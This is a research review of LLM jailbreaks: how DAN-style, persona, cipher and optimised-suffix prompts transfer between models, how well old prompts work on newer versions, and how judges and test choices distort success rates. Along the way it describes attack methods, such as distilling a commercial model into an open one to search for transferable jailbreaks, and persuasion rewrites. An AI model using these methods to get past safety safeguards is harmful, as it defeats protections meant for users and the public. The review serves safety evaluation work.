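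### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Researchers often describe jailbreaks as evolving. If they evolved as organisms do, by small changes to existing forms, most new jailbreaks would resemble earlier ones, and a safety fix that recognised the old wording would also catch many new ones.

Evolution by natural selection requires copying, variation among the copies, and selection, meaning that some variants leave more copies because of how they differ. Jailbreak families measure copying and variation reasonably well, at least for public posts, though they don't show who copied whom. The evidence for selection is much weaker. Votes reflect how many people saw a prompt as well as how well it worked, and prompts from small families worked almost as well as those from large ones.

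Shen and colleagues used software to represent the meaning of each prompt as a list of numbers, and plotted the results on a map for each month from January to April 2023. The January jailbreaks covered a wider area than those of later months. The researchers suggest that people experimented widely at first, when they knew little about what worked, and then settled on effective methods. Selection for success would produce this narrowing, but so would people copying famous prompts without comparing them with others. Telling the two apart would require testing many variants of the same jailbreak on the model version available when people posted them, and checking whether people copied the more successful variants more often.

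*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) tested successive versions of the DAN prompt. Later versions generally succeeded more often, and the most recent got past the restrictions in all 200 attempts. The researchers think this happened because OpenAI gradually learned to block the older patterns and people changed the prompt in response. If so, the newest DAN may have done best because OpenAI had not yet learned to block it, and it may have been no better than the original was in December 2022. Failed versions may also be missing from the series, because people have little reason to post and number a version that doesn't work.

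The DAN versions also show a limit of the comparison with biology. People rewrote DAN because the old text had failed, and they could test a change before posting it, whereas mutations occur regardless of what an organism needs. People could also combine ideas from several prompts or start again with only the general idea of role-play. Cultural evolution is a better comparison, since people also alter recipes and tools on purpose when they copy them. But it is less useful to developers for predicting new versions, because someone who understands why a prompt failed can make a large change in one step.

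Developers also deliberately block jailbreaks, and they are more likely to notice one that many people use. Popular prompts may therefore be copied more but stop working sooner. Shen and colleagues found that on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, jailbreaks from small families succeeded somewhat more often (0.162) than those from large ones (0.103), a reversal of the order in March. This is a hint of such an effect, but it could have other causes.

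Piet and colleagues conclude that universal jailbreaks changed gradually during 2023, slowly enough for a regularly retrained detector to keep up. However, about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in their data were made by repeatedly sampling the JailbreakChat exploits and attaching different payloads. The popularity of each exploit varies from day to day in those prompts, but its wording is fixed, so most of the rewriting that people did in 2023 could appear only in the remaining 900. Piet and colleagues also expect entirely new techniques to emerge over longer periods.

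## Why one prompt has different effects on different models

If someone pastes the original DAN jailbreak prompt into two chatbots, one may play the role while the other refuses, even though both received the same text. This is because each model uses its own weights to convert the text into numbers, and whether it refuses depends on those numbers.

### From text to refusal

A model splits a prompt into tokens and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Each layer then updates every token's list based on the tokens before it. By the later layers, the final token's list contains information about the whole prompt, and the model uses it to choose how its answer begins. Two models with different weights turn the same prompt into different lists.

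Different models may receive different text even when a user copies a jailbreak exactly, because the user's prompt is only part of the input. An operator can put a system prompt first, and the chat software adds markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, point out that safety training is closely tied to these markers.

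In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) examined how jailbreaks change the internal representations of four openly published models. For each kind of jailbreak, they compared the final-token representations of harmful requests with and without the jailbreak, and called the average difference a jailbreak vector. They then subtracted this vector from a model's representations while the model answered prompts that had previously jailbroken it.

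Subtracting a vector derived from one kind of jailbreak also stopped most jailbreaks of other kinds. The average success rate fell from 100% to below 14% with every vector, and usually to below 5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size reduced it only to between 57% and 71%. Very different jailbreak texts therefore seem to cause a similar change inside a model.

A jailbreak may work by weakening the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. Ball and colleagues estimated this signal by comparing harmful questions with similarly worded harmless ones. Effective jailbreaks weakened it in most of the models, but the jailbreaks that weakened it more weren't clearly more successful, so something else probably matters too.

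The same kinds of jailbreak succeeded at very different rates across the four models. The table gives success rates for 352 harmful requests. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Kind of jailbreak | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, an amoral character | 97% | 93% | 98% | 68% |
| Dev Mode v2 | 79% | 83% | 89% | 27% |
| Rules about writing style | 84% | 84% | 86% | 83% |
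| Request placed among poems | 33% | 53% | 30% | 63% |

MPT was the most resistant of the four models to Dev Mode v2, once the top-voted prompt on JailbreakChat, and the researchers thought even MPT's 27% was an overestimate. But it was also the most vulnerable to the poems. A prompt's failure on a new model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safer in general, because another prompt may work better on that model than on the old one.

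### What can happen to a copied prompt

The rules about writing style worked about equally well on all four models, as people hope a copied jailbreak will. But a model, or a filter in front of it, may recognise a jailbreak and refuse. This probably happened when the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused a request to add 1 and 1 that was placed inside a known jailbreak.

Some failed jailbreaks are harder to spot because the model seems to comply. Ball and colleagues' automatic judges reported an 85% success rate on Qwen for one kind of jailbreak that splits a request into pieces. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the model often just repeated the harmful question. In a talk about his study, Angell (2026) described a request for software to take control of someone else's computer, with the spelling garbled to get past the safeguards. The model didn't refuse, but it only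 explained SSH, a standard tool for logging in to a remote computer.

A role-play prompt can also fail if the model adopts the character's voice but gives no harmful information. A judge that checks only for refusals will record these failures as successes. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges significantly overestimated transfer for this reason.

A jailbreak can itself cause a refusal. Shen and colleagues got a detailed answer when they plainly asked GPT-3.5 to write campaign emails. They then made the same request with a jailbreak from the "Exception" family, whose prompts claim that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules. The model refused in character, replying that its sole purpose was to satisfy men's desires. The jailbreak worked in the sense that the model took on the character, but a model that ignored the role-play might have written the emails.

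### ChatGPT jailbreaks on other models in 2023

Shen and colleagues also tried their 55 jailbreaks, which people had originally written for ChatGPT, on models from other developers.

| Model and developer | No jailbreak | Average of 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.442 | 0.685 | 0.999 |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 0.477 | 0.656 | 0.950 |
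| ChatGLM (ZhipuAI) | 0.597 | 0.681 | 0.973 |
| PaLM2 (Google) | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.910 |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.939 |

On every model, at least one jailbreak succeeded more than 90% of the time. This shows that people could expect a good ChatGPT jailbreak to work on a rival's model. Dolly's result is little evidence of transfer, however, because the model answered 86% of the forbidden questions without any jailbreak.

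The jailbreaks raised PaLM2's success rate in some categories and lowered it in others, so on average they seem to have had almost no effect. For questions about illegal activity, the rate rose from 0.127 to 0.493, almost as high as on GPT-3.5. It fell in five of the 13 categories. For legal opinions, it dropped from 0.913 to 0.662, perhaps because role-play again kept the model from answering questions it would otherwise have answered.

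Among models not made by OpenAI, the jailbreaks raised the average success rate most on Vicuna, by 0.179. Vicuna's developers had trained it on text generated by ChatGPT. The result fits the idea that a model that imitates another also acquires its weaknesses, but one model is weak evidence.

### Similar models and shared weaknesses

Angell and colleagues tested this idea on a much larger scale in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They used 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to every prompt from every model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each of the roughly two million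 answers from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

The researchers defined a prompt's strength as the average of its ten scores and its success as the highest score. A prompt with nine scores of 0 and one score of 1 had a strength of only 0.1 but a success of 1. They counted a prompt as successful on a model if its highest score was at least 0.5.

They measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 harmless instructions. In each model, they took the final-token representation of every instruction from a layer about four-fifths of the way through. They then found the 100 other instructions with the closest representations, which they call its nearest neighbours. The numbers themselves aren't comparable between models, so the measure only asks whether both models place the same instructions near each other:

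> similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in either model

Suppose one instruction asks for a pasta recipe, and 60 of its 100 neighbours are the same in both models. The two lists contain 140 different instructions in total, so the similarity for this instruction is 60/140, or 0.43. The full measure pools the links from all 10,000 instructions.

A prompt was more likely to succeed on a second model if it was strong on the first, and its strength predicted success better when the two models were similar. The researchers measured this by calculating how often a prompt that succeeded on the second model had been stronger on the first than a prompt that failed on the second, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing. They did this for all 380 combinations of a first and a second model, then averaged the two directions for each pair.

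No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer, so similarity seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary. In his talk, Angell called the overall correlation between similarity and transfer loose.

The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, which the researchers take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with size. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama with 70 billion weights. Models from one family may share training data, which could make them both similar and vulnerable to the same prompts. The researchers also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the correlation somewhat stronger than it would be on new models.

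A listener at the talk raised a more basic objection, that training Llama to refuse more requests would change its refusals but might hardly change its representations of harmless text. Angell accepted that such cases could exist, but replied that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity for this purpose, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. The objection still matters for model updates, which may change a model's refusals and little else. The measure could then rate the old and new versions as nearly identical even if a jailbreak worked on only one of them.

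### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher), a method called distillation. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The training data also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals, so that it would keep refusing harmful requests, but none of the teacher's answers to such requests.

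Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that of an instruction's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, the number shared by both rose from about 44 to about 59. After the training, prompts that were strong on the student also did better on the teacher. This suggests that an attacker could collect ordinary answers from a commercial chatbot, train an open model to imitate them, and then look for jailbreaks on the imitation.

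This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed one model and left the other alone. But distillation may change more than similarity. If it made the student harder to jailbreak, for example, only the most powerful prompts would still count as strong on it, and those prompts would work better on almost any model. Training a student to imitate some third model would help separate these explanations. The researchers also tested only three pairs and one training set-up, and the gains in transfer didn't closely follow the gains in similarity during training.

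### Different answers from the same model

The same prompt can also have different effects on the same model. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, and a small difference at the start of an answer can decide whether the rest is a refusal. In Angell and colleagues' tests, nearly one prompt in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score across its ten answers. About a quarter had a gap of at least 0.75 between their lowest and highest scores, while most prompts' scores varied little or not at all. Some of the spread may come from the judge that scored the answers, since it is also a language model.

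Turning down the randomness in a model's sampling doesn't always make its answers consistent. Angell and colleagues cite earlier tests in which GPT-4's answers varied even at the setting that should always pick the most likely token.

A single test of a jailbreak is unreliable because the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds half the time on each of two models. Someone who tries it once on each has a 25% chance of seeing it work on the first and fail on the second, and may wrongly conclude that the second has better safeguards. People can make the same mistake when comparing one model before and after an update, so a forum user's report that a jailbreak has stopped working is weak evidence if they tried it only once.

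### Readable prompts and machine-optimised strings

Most jailbreaks that people share are readable. Researchers also use software to search for strings that make a particular model answer a harmful request, and these usually look like gibberish, with word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. If transfer between models depends on shared representations, readable prompts should transfer better than these strings. Different models learn from much the same human writing, while a string found by searching on one model may exploit a peculiarity of that model.

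*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* provides some support for this. Prompts that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than prompts that encode the request in a cipher, and the researchers attribute the difference to how models represent natural language. However, people can write cipher prompts by hand, so the result doesn't directly compare readable prompts with machine-optimised strings.

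Studies of optimised strings link transfer to both the requests and the models. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) used 10,000 strings per model to study when they carry over to other requests and other models. Requests that triggered a model's internal refusal signal less strongly were easier to jailbreak, which led to more transfer. A string may therefore seem to transfer well partly because of the requests that testers attached to it. Angell and colleagues also found that optimised strings transferred to the teacher model more often when researchers had made them on its distilled student.

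In *Snare* (2026), some adversarial strings that the researchers made on open models also worked on models with other designs, and those made on Llama 3 8B did so best. But there was almost no transfer between a model and a copy that the researchers had trained further. They had designed this extra training to defeat optimised strings, so an ordinary update would probably reduce transfer less.

*One Leak Away* (2025) studied jailbreaks on models that developers had adapted from a common base. The researchers used a prompt's representation in the base model to predict whether the prompt would also work on an adapted version. For versions of Llama 2 7B, their accuracy was about 75% or better. They trained the predictor on other adapted versions, so it wasn't memorising the one they tested. This suggests that ordinary adaptation leaves much of a model's vulnerability in place.

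Outside these experiments, optimised strings seem to have become less useful. Angell said in February 2026 that they don't work well on most current models, and that persona prompts and similar appeals are probably the most common and successful kind of attack.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) helps explain why optimised strings work inconsistently across models. It describes attacks that directly changed one model's internal representations instead of its text input. These changes jailbroke that model but failed on others. The paper also proves, for a simple case, that two networks can give the same output for every input while representing the inputs differently. A later version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, argues that text attacks transfer more readily because text is an input that language models share.

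An optimised string falls between these cases. Anyone can paste it into any chatbot, but optimisation software selected it for its effect on one model's calculations.

Such a string can still be universal in the sense that it works with many requests. In tests for *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence against these attacks, strings made for one harmful request also worked on others 51.3% of the time when the model had no added defence. Those tests don't show whether the strings would work on a different model.

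### Published prompts as training data

Developers take much of their training text from the web, where people have posted many jailbreaks, so a new model may already have been trained on a given jailbreak. If the training text shows jailbreaks followed by the answers they obtained, the model might learn to give similar answers. But if the developer includes known jailbreaks in refusal training, the model should learn to refuse them.

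Aithos' blog post *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* argues that published prompts can make models less safe. Aithos used a test scenario from November 2023 in which an assistant can trade illegally on inside information. They wrote 200 other versions with the same meaning but different lengths, and ran each version 100 times on each model. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. Llama 3.3 made it more than 85% of the time with the published wording and almost never with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 made it about 31% of the time with the published wording, and rarely with much shorter or much longer versions.

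Aithos suggest that Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 were exposed to the scenario in training and became more likely to fail on it. But they didn't check whether it was in either model's training data, and some of their training cutoff dates are community estimates. Claude Haiku 3 also failed more often on the published wording and versions of similar length, although Aithos believe it couldn't have been exposed to the scenario.

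A simpler explanation is that researchers tend to publish a test scenario because it produces the behaviour they are studying, so it isn't surprising if most rewordings produce that behaviour less often. The scenario also isn't a jailbreak, since nobody is trying to get past a refusal. The experiment shows that exact wording can matter a lot, but it is very weak evidence that publication caused the failures.

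The evidence that publishing jailbreaks makes later models refuse them is also weak. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 could have refused because it was trained on the published texts, or equally because of a separate filter. A more convincing test would be to train two copies of a model on the same data, with a set of published jailbreaks added to one copy's data, and compare how the copies respond to those jailbreaks and to new ones.

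### Copied or reinterpreted

The word "copied" accurately describes a jailbreak's text. It also describes the attack itself if the weights and everything else the model receives stay the same, as with a downloaded model run on its old settings, although individual answers will vary.

A different model usually reinterprets a prompt. A persona prompt can still work on a new model because many models represent its meaning in similar ways, and for the same reason it can often be reworded without losing its effect. The effect of a machine-optimised string, however, may depend on its exact characters, so people have to copy it precisely, and even a perfect copy may do nothing on another model.

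Estimating the number of successful attacks from a count of posts would require knowing which model version each person used, what the service added to the prompt, and how many times the person tried.

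## How old prompts fare on new model versions

When a developer releases a new model version, people already have jailbreaks that worked on earlier ones. A tester can find out how many still work by sending the same prompts to each version, but this only tests those exact prompts. To learn whether a method such as role-play still works, the tester has to write new prompts that use it for each version.

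On recent models from leading developers, prompts reused unchanged mostly fail. Freshly written prompts still succeed several percent of the time, and their success rate hasn't fallen steadily with each release.

### Fixed prompts on newer models

The bug-bounty programme 0DIN rewards people who report jailbreaks and other weaknesses in AI systems. It runs its catalogue of known jailbreaks on every new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reported that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5.

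The count for Fable 5 may be too low, because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall doesn't say how much of the catalogue 0DIN had tried by then. Assuming the untried jailbreaks would have worked at the same rate as the others, the full count would reach 91, the figure for Opus 4.8, only if 0DIN had tested about an eighth of the catalogue. Hall writes as though the run covered much more than that, so Fable 5 probably resisted more of these prompts than Opus 4.8.

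Hall also doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so the counts can't be turned into success rates. The share of jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 would be 87% if the catalogue holds 150, but only 6.5% if it holds 2,000. He doesn't say how often 0DIN tried each prompt, how it judged the answers, or whether the catalogue grew between tests. If it grew, the later models were tested on more jailbreaks, and the success rate fell more steeply than the counts did.

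A catalogue like this would probably show a decline even if models weren't getting safer. People report jailbreaks that work on current models, and nobody reports a prompt that fails on all of them, even if it would work on next year's. So every jailbreak in the catalogue starts as a success, and some will stop working just because a new model differs from the old one.

0DIN also has a commercial interest, because it sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, which Hall's article promotes. 0DIN gains by reporting that jailbreaks still work, so the falling counts are more credible than Hall's prediction that the number for Fable 5 is "bound to climb".

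*JailMeter* applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting 660 prompts on four Llama models and eight GPT models. The prompts generally succeeded less often on newer models, and this trend was clearest within a single model family.

However, the researchers wrote the prompts using two older models, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o-mini. This matters most for methods that adapt to their target. In PAIR, one of the 11, an attacking model reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt in response. If the refusals come from GPT-4o-mini, the finished prompt is tailored to that model, and sending it to a later model tests whether that text transfers. Someone who ran PAIR directly against the later model might do much better. *JailMeter* is therefore better evidence that old prompts fail than that old methods fail.

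*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on fixed wording. This red-team study tested each model with 7,826 harmful requests, each put in six fixed disguises, including ciphers and a role-play in the style of DAN. Of the 46,956 attempts per model, only 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). This agrees with 0DIN's finding that Fable 5 resists known prompts better, although even Opus 4.8 resisted nearly all of these.

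### Old prompts on small open models

Jailbreak prompts from 2023 forums evidently still work on some small models that anyone can download, and the choice of model matters more than how recent the model is. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested 73 jailbreaks that its researchers had taken from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and published datasets, or had adapted themselves. Gemma 3 1B gave a vulnerable answer to 49 of the 53 prompts it replied to, Llama 3.2 3B to 36 of 52, and Qwen3 1.7B to 8 of 55. About a quarter of the prompts timed out on each model, and these may not have been typical, since long and complicated prompts caused the most trouble.

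*Jailbreak Archaeology*, by the research programme Failure First, tested whether a prompt's age affects its success. It tried jailbreaks in the styles of 2022 to 2025 on two small models, with five prompts of each style per model. DAN-style prompts from 2022 and 2023 succeeded zero times out of five on Llama 3.2 and three times out of five on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Prompts from 2025 that exploit a model's step-by-step reasoning succeeded twice on Llama 3.2 and three times on DeepSeek-R1.

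Failure First suggests that models resist older attacks better than newer ones. The Llama results fit this, but on DeepSeek-R1 the oldest prompts worked as well as the newest. With only five prompts per group, one different answer changes a success rate by 20 percentage points. Failure First calls its findings preliminary and includes no significance tests, and language models rather than people checked the answers. The two models also come from different developers, so the test can't show what happens when one developer updates a model.

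It does show that DAN-style prompts could still get past the safeguards of a model released in 2025. When Failure First later tried its full set of 64 prompts on two much larger models, GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost none succeeded. Anthropic's service filtered out 18 of the prompts before they reached Claude, so those 18 didn't test the model itself.

### New prompts against Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

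Franco also tested two methods that write a new prompt for every request. In the simpler one, an attacking model rewrites the request once, using a persuasive technique such as an appeal to authority. In the other, a tree search, the attacking model writes several versions, tries them on the target and rewrites the promising ones. Five models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four agreed that it was.

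The study includes Fable 5.1, a newer model that Anthropic released in September 2026.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

By the combined rates, Anthropic's models became harder to jailbreak and then easier again. 0DIN's counts don't contradict this, because they stop at Fable 5, which did better than Opus 4.8 in both sources. Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak by the combined rate, but Franco didn't try the fixed disguises on it, so it may resist old texts as well as Fable 5 does.

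All three models faced the same requests, search limits and panel of judges. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also faced the same attacking model, Qwen3-32B, so the effort behind those two results was well matched. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, so part of the increase could come from a better attacker.

Franco argues that a better attacker can't explain all the results, because it should help about equally with both methods and with every kind of request. But the increase was far larger for persuasion, and tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

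Neither argument is very strong. Tree search gives a mediocre attacker many chances to improve a prompt, while a single rewrite depends entirely on the attacker's first attempt, so a better writer could easily matter more for a single rewrite. The child-safety improvement also appeared only under tree search; under persuasion, successes on the same requests rose from 1 to 34. Franco accepts that the size of the difference is uncertain and that repeating the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle it. An 18-fold rise under persuasion is a lot to attribute to the attacker alone, so Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

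The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must agree that a jailbreak succeeded. When one vote is enough, Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher jailbreak rate than Fable 5.1 (10.39% against 9.91%), but when all five must agree, Fable 5.1's rate is three times that of Opus 4.8 (4.11% against 1.37%). Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

### Silence and resistance

Much of Fable 5's lead under tree search came from empty replies, which can't be harmful. It returned text for only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. The gaps remained for persuasion, which succeeded 3.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

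Which figures matter depends on the question. An empty reply is useless to someone trying a jailbreak, so for that person the lower overall rate is real. But a developer who wants the next version to answer more harmless questions may loosen whatever caused the empty replies, and some old prompts could then start working again. The figures also don't cleanly measure the model itself, because the prompts Fable 5 answered aren't the same set that Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5 may have given empty replies to the very prompts that were most likely to succeed.

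The three models also failed on different subjects. Phishing and ransomware requests succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus 4.8 and almost never on the Fable models. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any subject in the study. Misinformation requests succeeded most often on Fable 5, at 21.7%. An update that stops a jailbreak on one subject may therefore make the model easier to jailbreak on another.

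Software can produce new wording easily. In the tree searches against both Fable models, more than half of the successes came at the first step. This helps explain how a method can keep working while its old texts fail, because an attacker doesn't need the old text if one or two automatic rewrites will work.

### Time and money needed to break a model

Testers can also measure how much work it takes to find any jailbreak, without fixing the prompts or the method. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured this in expert time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His AISI team broke the first in about 10 minutes and the second in over seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same month, describes this as a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find a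 jailbreak for biological misuse.

The 10 minutes and the seven hours measure somewhat different work. On the first model, the team used a public attack it already knew, so the result shows that an old jailbreak still worked. On the second, the team presumably spent most of the time finding a new one. A developer that blocks one famous attack can greatly increase the measured time, because the next tester has to search for another. That is a real gain for the developer, but later releases won't necessarily add hours at the same rate.

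Davies called time a rough metric, and other figures from the talk show why. On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He didn't name the two models in the 40-fold comparison. If they came from different companies, some of the increase could be due to the company rather than the six months between them. But the testers had six more months of practice when they reached the second model, which should have made them faster.

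The team had found jailbreaks for every model it tested. Davies attributed the improvement to companies' work on safeguards, including separate classifiers, rather than to greater model capability. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Grey Swan, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. A newer, more capable model therefore isn't necessarily safer, and Franco's results for Fable 5.1 are at least consistent with that.

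In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but they did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold. All four models were tested under identical conditions, but because the test compared different companies' models at one time, it can't show whether any company's models had improved.

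Fable 5 held out in FAR.AI's testing, even though 0DIN had 11 working jailbreaks on the day the model was released and Franco obtained 620 harmful answers from it. FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous fields, which companies defend most heavily, while Franco counted single answers across ten broad categories, from insults to malware. A model can give many harmful answers on lightly defended subjects and still have no reusable jailbreak for the heavily defended ones.

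### Jailbreaks that make a model safer

An old jailbreak can backfire. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. They sent each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with known jailbreak techniques applied, and analysed 11 single-message techniques. On average, though, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a 7.57-percentage-point increase that they call the resilience gap.

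Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests.

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations and can't yet choose between them. A model may recognise the jailbreak and refuse any request that contains it, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in late 2023. It may misunderstand a disguised request and answer something else. Or it may give a harmful answer in an unusual format that the judge doesn't recognise. Only the first explanation would mean that training or filtering had made the old prompt useless.

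Under the second explanation, a request in cipher fails on a model that can't decode it but will start to work on a later version that can, unless the developer has trained that version to refuse such requests. Similarly, *JailMeter* reports that jailbreaks sometimes had lower success rates on small models because those models couldn't follow complicated prompts. A prompt's success rate can therefore rise with capability before safety training lowers it, and a test that begins with early models too weak to follow the prompt wouldn't show the reason for the rise.

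Not all old methods did badly. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time on average, the highest rate of any category, while encodings and small changes to the wording succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Role-play still works as a method on many downloadable models three years after DAN, but one fixed version of it, Franco's DAN-style template, almost never worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the MLCommons researchers first tried each attack on three models and picked its most successful configuration. One of those models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the eight they then tested.

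### Changed test sets

The resilience gap for text models was 19.8 percentage points in v0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.57 in v1.0, less than a year later. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from this drop that models had become far more resistant, because they changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the judge between versions.

The choice of models alone could account for most of the drop. In v1.0, the three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, slightly more than the old figure. The average over all eight models was 7.57, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. The benchmark would have shown no improvement if it had included only the smaller models, and almost no effect from jailbreaks if it had included only the larger ones.

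The resilience gap, the increase in the unsafe rate under attack, can mislead even on a fixed set of requests if the plain requests already get harmful answers. Under attack, the unsafe rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. These changes suggest a serious weakness to jailbreaks for violent crimes and resistance for sexual content, although the rates under attack are nearly the same. If a new version refuses more plain requests and does no better against jailbreaks, its resilience gap will grow even though the model has become safer.

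### Changed judges

The choice of judge causes even larger differences than the choice of test set. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the answers in several ways. One attack translated the requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only checked for stock phrases of refusal gave it a success rate of 96.0%. A stricter judge, a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, gave it 2.7%. Many of the answers were neither refusals nor useful to an attacker. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers just translated the request back into English.

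The stricter judge may instead count too few successes. It used the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. *JailMeter* tested StrongREJECT's method with a different model as judge, and the method missed about three-quarters of the answers that people had marked as successful jailbreaks. In *JailMeter*'s set of 330 difficult answers, people marked 22% as successes. The reported error rates imply that StrongREJECT would have marked about 8%, and a more lenient judge, from the benchmark JailbreakRadar, about 92%.

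Using the same judge for every model version helps, but the judge's errors can change when the models' answers do. In Failure First's results, a keyword judge rated GPT-5.2 Codex's answers harmful for 75% of the prompts and Llama 3.2's for 32%. After language models reviewed the answers, the figures fell to 0% and 16%. Codex wrote long, structured refusals, which the keyword judge counted as harmful. The two models weren't tested on the same set of prompts, but a judge like this could easily make a developer's new model look more dangerous because it explained its refusals better.

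Keyword judges also miss some successes. Franco read a sample of answers from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had marked as harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational preamble and then supplied what the user had asked for. A judge that checked only the first sentence would have counted these as failures.

The MLCommons results also suggest that errors depend on the kind of answer. On a set of answers labelled by people, the benchmark's judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it made that mistake as often on the benchmark itself, the benchmark would report at least 37.9% unsafe answers even for a perfectly safe model. It reported only 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for jailbreaks. The judge must therefore be much more accurate on the benchmark as a whole, presumably because clear refusals are easy to recognise. If so, a new model that gives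 more ambiguous answers will get more false alarms than an old one that simply refuses.

Updating the judge also makes later scores incomparable with earlier ones. *JailMeter* ran StrongREJECT's instructions on several increasingly capable models. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, StrongREJECT stopped recognising any of the successful jailbreaks. A tester who switched to the newest judge midway through a series could therefore record a fall to zero even though the tested models had not changed.

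### Changed numbers of attempts

A success rate also depends on how many tries each prompt gets. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test on the model Vicuna, a method that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that hides the request in nested fiction succeeded on 32%. The researchers then raised the fiction prompt from one answer to five and cut the rewriting method from five searches to one. The ranking reversed, with 66% for fiction and 16% for rewriting. If a tester had made the same changes between two model versions, the fiction prompt would have seemed more effective on the new version and the rewriting method less effective.

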